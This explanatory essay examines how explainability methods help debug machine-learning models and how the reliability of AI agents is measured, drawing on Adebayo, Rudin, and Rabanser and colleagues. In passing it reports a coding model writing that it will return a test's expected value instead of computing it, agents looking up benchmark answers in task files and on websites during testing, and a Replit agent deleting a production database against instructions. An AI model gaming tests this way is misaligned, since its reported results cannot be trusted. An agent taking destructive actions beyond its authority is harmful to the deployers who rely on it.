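# Reliability of deployed AI systems, and how far explanations help to find and fix their bugs

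## What counts as a bug in a trained model, and what an explanation shows

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Hospitals, lenders and software firms now use AI systems for decisions where mistakes can have serious consequences. Many of these systems use machine-learning models whose inner workings people cannot read directly. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make these models understandable to people. One reason researchers give for this work is that a developer who can see how a model reaches its outputs should find it easier to debug, and a debugged model should fail less often.

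The word "bug" has a clear meaning in ordinary software but a much less clear one in a trained model, and "explanation" covers several techniques that have little in common.

### Wrong behaviour without a wrong line of code

In an ordinary program, a person wrote the rule that produces the wrong output, so a patient programmer can find the line. A learned model contains no such line. In supervised learning, the most common setting, developers collect *n* examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer, or label, $y_i$. They choose a family of functions $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, the parameters. A training procedure then searches for the parameters that give the smallest average penalty, or loss, $\ell$:

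$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

A model can be wrong for its purpose even when all the code for this search is correct and the search succeeds, because training favours whatever lowers the loss on those particular examples. Suppose that all the horse photographs in a collection come from one website, which stamps its pictures with a watermark. Using the watermark to identify horses then lowers the loss very well. A programmer who opens the finished model will find a great many numbers, but nothing that states that the model relies on the watermark.

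The horse example comes from Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also offers a formal definition. A bug occurs on an example $x_k$ when

$$\lVert f_\theta(x_k) - y_k \rVert \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance that the user sets. If a house is worth $100,000 and the designer can live with an error of under $10,000, a prediction of $95,000 passes and a prediction of $50,000 is a bug.

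The definition is easy to apply, but it places the bug in the output. The watermark model answers correctly on every watermarked horse, so by this definition it has no bug until someone gives it an image of a horse from another website. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make the same point about benchmarks: two models can behave identically while one relies on a sound mechanism and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. It is clearer to call the bad output a failure and keep "bug" for the fault in the data, training, code or serving that leads to it, whether or not a test has exposed the fault. (Serving is the software that passes live inputs to a finished model.) Adebayo uses both senses, since he also describes a bug as "contamination" in the process that produces the predictions.

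### Where bugs come from

Adebayo sorts bugs by whether they contaminate the data, the model or the inputs at test time. Sorting them slightly more finely, by origin, is more useful here because a bug's origin largely determines how to fix it.

- Labels and data: annotators gave the wrong label to about 30 percent of a sample of a thousand examples from a Google dataset of emotions in text, according to a check that Adebayo cites.
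- Spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general: Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a hip-fracture detector relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray.
- Training objective or reward: Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores how likely patients are to keep to the treatment.
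- Code and serving: the training script scales images one way and the live service scales them another way.
- A mismatch between training and use: a classifier that learned to separate birds from dogs receives a photograph of a shoe and returns "dog".

These origins overlap, which can make it hard to tell which one caused a failure. Adebayo calls a signal spurious when its correlation with the label changes widely from one setting to another. In his example, a hospital's tag on a chest X-ray has a correlation of 0.8 with a diagnosis of pneumonia at one hospital and 0.0 at a second, where the images have no tags. A model that relies on the tag takes a shortcut, which doesn't hurt its accuracy until the setting changes. A team that sees accuracy fall at the second hospital can't tell from the fall alone whether the model depended on the tag or the patients there are different. Removing the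 tags would fix only the first problem, while the second would require new data.

A model can learn a shortcut from very few training examples. Adebayo cites Leino and Fredrikson, who traced a face-recognition model's labelling of pink backgrounds as "Tony Blair" to a single training photograph. Other researchers he cites found that three examples could be enough. Reading through a large dataset is therefore not a promising way to find the examples responsible.

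Ordinary software faults also occur in machine learning, and programmers have older and better tools than explanations for dealing with them. Some of these faults are hard to miss because they stop a model from learning, such as one that leaves a simple digit recogniser below 70 percent accuracy on its own training data. The case for using explanations mostly concerns models that trained successfully and appear to work.

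### The four steps of debugging

Debugging in the full sense means noticing a failure, locating its cause, repairing it, and verifying that the repair holds. Adebayo gives the example of a model that sorts X-rays of children's hands into age groups and relies on a hospital tag in the image to identify one of the groups. A radiologist might notice that the model puts children from another hospital in the wrong group. Locating the cause means tracing those errors to the tag. The repair might be to blank out the tags and retrain the model. Verifying the repair then requires new images from elsewhere, because the retrained model may have learned another shortcut, such as recognizing the scanner.

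Adebayo's own account has three steps: detect, diagnose and repair. He takes it from Jonas and Kording, who asked in 2017 whether the methods of neuroscience could explain a microprocessor, and held that a person who can repair a broken system understands it. Adebayo argues that a complex system breaks because a component, or a connection between components, has failed. To repair it, a person must know what each component normally does and how the components fit together, which he says amounts to understanding the system.

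He considers the obvious objection that switching a device off and on often fixes it without any understanding of the fault. He replies that such fixes are unreliable and won't prevent later breakdowns. That seems right, but it is also why verification should count as a separate step, since only a later check can show whether the restart fixed the fault or just happened to get the device working again.

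The analogy is weaker in one respect. Engineers specified what each part of a microprocessor does, but nobody did this for the parts of a neural network, so a person repairing one has no record of normal behaviour to compare it with. Lee and colleagues describe the problems that appear in language models. Changing an internal feature that researchers believe controls one behaviour may change several. The intervention may also work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, or several different features may all appear to control the same behaviour. They write that the comparison with debugging collapses under those conditions.

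### What the methods of explanation provide

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, give decision trees, rule-based models and linear approximations as the usual examples, provided they are small. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

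The difference is large for debugging. The developer of a small decision tree reads the model itself, so she can find and edit a bad rule before it causes a failure. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, and if it misdescribes the model, she will look for the wrong fault. Interpretable models also have drawbacks. Langer and colleagues note that they can lose predictive power, that only people with some expertise can read them, and that developers cannot build every system this way. Concept bottleneck models are a compromise in which a network first predicts concepts that experts have named, then derives its answer from them. An expert can correct a wrong concept immediately, but somebody has to label the concepts first, and Lee and colleagues point out that they transfer poorly to other tasks.

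Feature attribution is the most familiar post hoc method. It scores how much each part of an input contributes to the output, and for images the scores usually appear as a heat map. The simplest version takes the gradient $\partial f_\theta(x)/\partial x_j$, which measures how much the output would change if pixel *j* changed slightly. This is a white-box method because it uses the model's internal values. LIME, a well-known black-box method, uses only inputs and outputs. It alters the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them. Both methods are meant to help developers notice and locate bugs. A bright patch over a hospital tag would be a warning even if the model had never made an error. However, the map shows only a place in the input, so the developer still has to work out a repair.

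Training-data attribution traces an output back to the examples the model learned from. Ideally, one would remove training example *i*, train again to get new parameters $\theta_{-i}$, and measure the change in loss on the case in question:

$$\Delta_i = \ell\big(f_{\theta_{-i}}(x_{\text{test}}), y_{\text{test}}\big) - \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_{\text{test}}), y_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Retraining a large model once per example takes far too much computation, so methods such as influence functions use gradients to estimate how the model would change. The developer gets a ranked list of training examples and can check those at the top for wrong labels or odd images. This helps her locate the bug and suggests a repair, which is to correct or drop the bad examples and then retrain.

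Much recent work on language models uses sparse autoencoders. At a given layer of the model, a passage of text produces a list of internal values. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites those values as a longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given text, and then reconstructs the original values from that list. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number or size of active features. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and give it a meaning, such as "refusing a request". They hope to use features to locate the internal cause of a behaviour and to repair that behaviour by steering, which means pushing the internal values towards or away from a feature while the model runs. The features depend on the text the autoencoder was trained on. Lee and colleagues cite a case from 2024 in which Kissane and colleagues identified a refusal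 feature on chat-formatted text that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer. This written reasoning fits neither family well, because the model itself generates it rather than a separate method. It is the easiest explanation to obtain, and reading it takes no special skill. It is mainly useful for noticing bugs. If a coding model writes that it will return the value the test expects and skip the calculation, the reader learns that there may be a bug and has a possible cause to check. However, the written reasoning is itself a product of the same training as the answer, and nothing in that training guarantees that the written steps are the ones that determined the answer.

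None of these methods helps much directly with verifying a repair. A heat map that no longer highlights the tag is encouraging, but the developer still has to test the repaired model on new cases.

### Where the claim came from

Doshi-Velez and Kim, in one of the early attempts to organize the field, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a person in terms she can understand. They argue that people need interpretability when they cannot specify a problem completely. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. But nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every confounding factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. An explanation is one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

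They treat reliability as separate from interpretability. They define reliability and robustness as reaching certain levels of performance when parameters or inputs vary, and they say that interpretability can help people judge "qualitatively" whether a system has such properties. This is a modest role, because it helps people check for reliability but doesn't provide it. They also say that some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation. One of their reasons is that people have studied some problems well enough, and validated the solutions in real use, to trust them. On their view, testing and experience can establish reliability without any explanation.

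Their list of purposes does not include debugging. They come closest in their advice on evaluation, where they propose judging an explanation by its effect on the real task, such as whether it leads to "better identification of errors". They add that the evaluation should match the claim. By that rule, the claim that explanations help with debugging needs studies in which somebody tries to find or fix a bug.

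A survey by Langer and colleagues suggests that few such studies existed four years later. They searched more than 100 publications for the aims that explainability might serve and listed 29. One is "debugability", which they define as "Identify and fix errors and bugs" and assign to developers. They cite 29 publications for this aim, but 26 of those linked explainability to debugging without investigating the link empirically. The other three, which they count as evidence, give little support to a general claim about machine learning. They concern end users debugging a simple text classifier, large errors in retail forecasts, and why certain grid problems have no solution.

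Langer and colleagues do not include reliability in their list. The closest entries are robustness, safety and verification (their term for checking that a system does what it should), all three listed without empirical support. They assign safety to users and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use), but robustness, verification and debuggability to developers. Deployers would therefore benefit from better debugging only indirectly, through what developers do with it.

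In the same paper, Langer and colleagues draw a distinction more valuable than the list, between a system having a property and someone being able to know that it does. Explanations always bear on what people can know. They change the system itself at most indirectly, when someone uses what they have learned to identify a fault and begin a repair, so even an accurate diagnosis can leave the system as unreliable as before.

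By 2022, post hoc explanations had become the de facto tools for debugging models, according to Adebayo, who calls that status "unjustified". He attributes their popularity partly to a 2016 demonstration in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used LIME to show that an image classifier relied on snow in the background. Many new methods followed, about 46 for images alone by one count he cites, with little guidance on which method suits which bug. Leavitt and Morcos had already called for better scientific practice in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). Lee and colleagues cite their complaint that heat maps and similar pictures often build intuition without making a testable claim.

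Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could find and fix the root causes of bad behaviour if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behaviour in new conditions. They rate four families of methods against those standards, and none meets all three. Concept bottleneck models pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are the researchers' judgements in a position paper that reports no new experiments.

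## How the reliability of deployed AI systems is defined and measured

To find out whether a repair has made a system more reliable, a team has to measure its reliability before and after. Engineers have a definition for this purpose that is older than machine learning. If $T$ is the time at which a system first fails, its reliability over a period $t$ is

$$R(t) = \Pr(T > t \mid \text{stated operating conditions})$$

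Reliability is the probability that a system runs for a given period without failing. The period can be measured in hours, miles or tasks.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about an AI system's reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. If an airline announces that its refund chatbot is 99 percent reliable, the figure means little until the airline explains whether a polite refusal counts as a failure, whether the figure covers questions in Spanish, and how many checked conversations it is based on. If the airline then changes the prompt, the model or the refund database, its evidence for the affected parts is out of date and it has to test them again.

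Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action or a privacy breach as a failure even when the system completes its task. For generative models, they also count a correct answer that follows from unsound reasoning as a failure. A system succeeds if it admits that it cannot support a conclusion and hands the case to a person. Under this definition, outputs alone are not enough to measure reliability fully, and a model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of how it reached its answer.

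### What standards and law ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same definition in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. NIST pairs reliability with validity, meaning there is objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of a specific use. The pairing is useful because a system can consistently do the wrong thing. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" as a separate characteristic, and asserts that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor.

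The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

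### What deployers and users each need to know

A deployer needs to know how often a system fails, how bad the failures are, and whether a change has made the system better or worse. Pan and colleagues show that failure counts are not enough for this, using records of self-driving cars on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The records list the miles driven and every disengagement, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode.

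| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (could be zero) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (could be zero) |

Waymo has the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Its apparent improvement is doubtful. Its monthly counts vary about twice as much as the simplest statistical model for counts assumes, which treats disengagements as independent chance events. After a correction for this extra variation, Waymo's trend is no longer distinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course is to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

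Even these data have a large gap, because disengagement counts leave out hazardous behaviour that nobody interrupted. The records are worse for AI systems that use software tools. Pan and colleagues know of no field repository that pairs each failure with the number of tasks or tool calls attempted, and without that number one cannot calculate a failure rate from incident reports.

An average failure rate does little to help a user decide whether to rely on a particular output. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* suggests that many users have noticed this difficulty. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people took part. Claude then sorted their answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7 percent, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent and loss of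 autonomy at 21.9 percent. The unreliability category includes invented facts and citations, and also the burden of checking, which can cancel out the benefit of using AI.

The respondents were volunteers who already used one company's product, and one person could voice several concerns. The survey therefore provides evidence of what worries Claude users, but little evidence of how often the systems fail. Users may also misjudge when to step in. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an AI agent.

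How much reliability a deployer should demand depends partly on whether people check the system's output. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can work with one that is right nine times out of ten. The same error rate is less acceptable in a refund system that fails unpredictably and whose decisions nobody reviews.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the classical definition of reliability can yet apply to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous. It may also encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, while the software around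 it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues instead propose twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

Pan and colleagues adopt the same four and add recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the system over time). Pan and colleagues want each deployer to define failure for its own system, while Rabanser and colleagues want to compare many models on common tasks now. But Rabanser and colleagues also say that formal definitions should follow, so the two groups disagree less than it might seem.

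Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another group had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero.

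### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. For $N$ tasks, with $p_k$ the share of successful runs on task $k$, it is

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(2p_k - 1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is $p(1-p)$ and peaks at 0.25 when successes and failures are equally common. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

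Suppose two agents are both 80 percent accurate. Agent A has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest. Agent A's consistency is $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and agent B's is 1. If each agent attempts every task five times, agent A succeeds all five times on about 33 percent of tasks ($0.8^5$), and agent B on 80 percent. But agent A succeeds at least once on nearly every task. A team that can recognise a good result and discard the others might well prefer agent A, but an airline that gets one attempt per customer would not. Once the airline knows which requests agent B can't handle, it can send them to a person.

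The figure of 0.36 uses agent A's true success rate, which no tester can observe. With five runs per task, agent A would score about 0.49 on average, because the results of a few runs often look more uniform than the true success rate would suggest. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains that the metric is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate the results of further runs. The dashboard also reports a correction to the formula in the first preprint, which gave zero to every task with both successes and failures, after four outside readers pointed out the mistake.

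With the corrected formula, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. An agent can score high by failing consistently. The least accurate one, which solves 16.7 percent of tasks, scores 0.80, higher than ten of the others. Smaller models often match or exceed larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses across runs. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varies widely, especially on GAIA, so costs are hard to predict.

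### Robustness

Robustness is the share of an agent's normal accuracy that remains when conditions change, with a ceiling of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\, 1\right)$$

In separate tests, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail, altered formats such as dates and field names, and had a language model reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning. The rewordings imitate how hurried users write, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.

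Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered formats, but they differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline request in τ-bench leads to only a few valid actions however the customer phrases it, whereas slightly misreading a research question in GAIA can send the agent off on a different search.

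The fault test was mild, which weakens the contrast between broken tools and reworded requests. The test software starts a fault on 20 percent of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery. An error reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2 percent of calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice and omit, for example, database migrations and new versions of software interfaces.

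### Predictability

Predictability comes closest to what users need, because it concerns whether an agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then sorted the tasks into $B$ groups by confidence and calculated

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

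Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the group's tasks that the agent solved, and $\bar{c}_b$ is the agent's average confidence on the group's tasks. A well-calibrated agent solves, for example, about 70 percent of the tasks on which it reports 70 percent confidence.

An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a user decide which outputs to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Uninformative ratings would score about 0.5.

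Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. On the dashboard, the most accurate agent solves 80.0 percent of tasks but scores only 0.54 for discrimination. A user of that agent would know roughly how often it fails but could barely tell which tasks it would fail.

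For the overall predictability score, the researchers use neither of these metrics directly. They use the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result:

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(y_k - c_k)^2$$

Here $c_k$ is the agent's confidence on task $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score rises with better calibration and discrimination, but also with accuracy. An agent that always reports full confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. A more capable model can therefore look more predictable without being better at recognising its own mistakes.

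### Safety

Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm follows when it does. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks with no violation. For each task with a violation, the researchers take the worst one and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average of those weights. The safety score combines the two:

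$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

The safety score is 1 minus risk, where risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, a measure Pan and colleagues also recommend. This score can hide how severe the violations are. An agent with low-severity violations on 8 percent of tasks scores 0.98, and so does an agent with high-severity violations on 2 percent. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and advise deployers to treat any decline in safety as a hard limit.

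The newest models break rules much less often than older ones. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds are the most common type of violation. A language model, GPT-4o, identified the violations and rated their severity, so its mistakes could affect these results.

### Whether reliability lags behind capability

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that this score has improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily.

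Comparing the two slopes requires care because a point of accuracy is not equivalent to a point of reliability. On the dashboard, accuracy runs from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The more accurate agents also mostly rank higher for reliability. Individual cases are better evidence than the slopes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, were more accurate than their predecessors but were no more reliable on GAIA.

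The Princeton researchers also report that agents could find the answers to the GAIA benchmark during the tests. The file with a task's input also contained its answer, file paths revealed which benchmark was in use, and in many cases agents went to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version. Other limits they list include the use of only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at settings that maximise accuracy.

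Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are replying to a more basic objection, that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a perfect agent, since an agent that never fails is consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time.

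In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they could be wrong about the importance of unpredictable failures, because people may not mind them in an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time. But they argue that unsupervised work with high stakes needs an accuracy of between 99.9 and 99.999 percent, and they don't think agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Their thresholds are a judgement, but arithmetic supports the general point. If failures are independent, an agent with 99 percent accuracy has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. At 99.999 percent accuracy, the chance is 99.9 percent.

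They also acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99, though two years of data are not enough to show whether they are right.

Another way to see the gap between capability and reliability is to compare the lengths of task an agent can complete at different success rates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does this for software tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To find it, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to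 the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

In May 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task it completes half the time, at 16 hours or more, the most METR's tasks could reliably measure. The 80 percent horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, shorter by a factor of at least five. Deployers often need a success rate much higher than 80 percent. If the same curve held that far, the 99 percent horizon would be about four minutes or less, though this is an extrapolation.

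METR's time horizons don't measure consistency. A model could reach a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length by solving the same half of the tasks every time, or by having an even chance of solving each one.

### From a score to a cause

Agent B is also easier to debug than agent A. Its failures recur on every run, so a developer can reproduce one, change something and see whether it goes away. With agent A, one success after a change is very little evidence of a fix, because the run might have succeeded without the change. Rabanser and colleagues make this point when they defend measuring consistency separately. Still, knowing which tasks agent B fails isn't enough to work out what is wrong with it.

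Pan and colleagues sort failures by where they arise: in a technical component, in the loop through which an agent checks its work and stops, in actions it takes beyond its authority, or in how several agents and their overseers work together. One failure can involve several of these. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have failed. The deployer can count the incident and rate its severity, but can't tell from the count whether to update the documents, make the model check dates or change what the technician sees. They report that the type and location of a fault remain difficult to identify even with detailed logs of an agent's steps.

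A failure rate may be enough for some deployers, if testing alone can establish that a system is reliable, but developers also need to know why a system failed in order to repair it. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database against instructions, the severity metric would have rated the action as highly harmful. Developers could not have learned from that rating whether the agent had lost track of the instruction, misread it or mistaken the database for a test copy, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

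## Arguments for and against explanation as a route to reliability

The main argument for explanation is based on faults that the available test data cannot expose. A test can measure how often a system fails only if it includes cases on which the system would fail.

### Two models with the same score

Imagine a factory that wants a model to spot cracked parts in photographs. Suppose each photograph comes down to two features. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if a dark line crosses the part and 0 if not. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the photographer used a bright lamp and 0 if not. Inspectors switched on the bright lamp only for parts they already knew to be cracked, so the two features agree in all 10,000 photographs. Two models then fit the data perfectly:

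$$f_A(x) = x_1 \qquad\qquad f_B(x) = x_2$$

Model A relies on the crack and model B relies on the lamp. If the factory holds back 2,000 photographs as a test, both models give the same answer on every one, so neither accuracy nor any other score based only on outputs can distinguish them. Then the factory replaces its lamps with a single ordinary one, which makes $x_2$ 0 for every part, and model B passes them all. If 5 percent of the parts are cracked, model B misses every crack but is still 95 percent accurate.

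The two features don't have to agree perfectly for this to happen. If they disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the photographs, the two models' accuracies can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a random test set of 1,000 photographs has about a 37 percent chance of containing none on which the features disagree.

A developer who reads the two formulas sees the difference at once. She could also find it without looking inside the models, by photographing one cracked part under the ordinary lamp and running both models on the photograph, but she would have to think of the lamp first. The main advantage of inspection over testing is that it can show her which condition to vary. Photographs from another factory might also expose the flaw in model B without anyone suspecting the lamp, but only if that factory uses its lamps differently.

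Inspection is less decisive when the model is a neural network, because nobody has labelled its internal values. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that leads to the masculine form. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but not if it responds to men. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which it responds to, so even after looking inside the model, the researcher needs new ones, for example about a female doctor.

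### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The formulas for models A and B are easy to read because they are simple. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. She points out that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be a copy of it, and if people could read the copy, they wouldn't need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.

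An explanation can predict every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model works. On the factory's photographs, "the model looks for dark lines" predicts every output of model B but hides its fault. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so Rudin argues that a race-based model could approximate COMPAS even if COMPAS never used race directly. In that case, a developer who trusted the explanation might look for a race variable that wasn't there.

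She also objects that many explanations leave out what a person needs to know. In one of her examples, the heat map for why an image might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one for why it might show a transverse flute. Both maps show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses that part. A team that adds such a method to a faulty black box then has to troubleshoot two models.

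Her best evidence on debugging comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and cable records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came when the team interpreted its results, found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and processed the data again. This account comes from a participant, and there was no comparison team working with black boxes, but it shows how a readable model could improve accuracy by leading to better data.

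Simple models can also be more reliable because people make fewer mistakes when they use them. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff have a 1 percent chance of mistyping each input, independently of the others, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error.

### Accuracy and cost

Rudin says the usual objection to readable models, that they must predict less well, is a myth, especially for data with a modest number of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. As evidence she offers a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

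That comparison is weaker than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it with machine learning. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods predict re-arrest about as accurately as interpretable ones, but it may be that no method predicts re-arrest very well. She says that developers can make image models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her argument does not extend easily to a language model that answers customers' emails, because emails are not short lists of meaningful features.

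Cost is the other objection. CORELS searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i\big] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of training examples that the list gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. A person who knows the field must also choose the features. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analyst who can do this, but argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the analyst's time.

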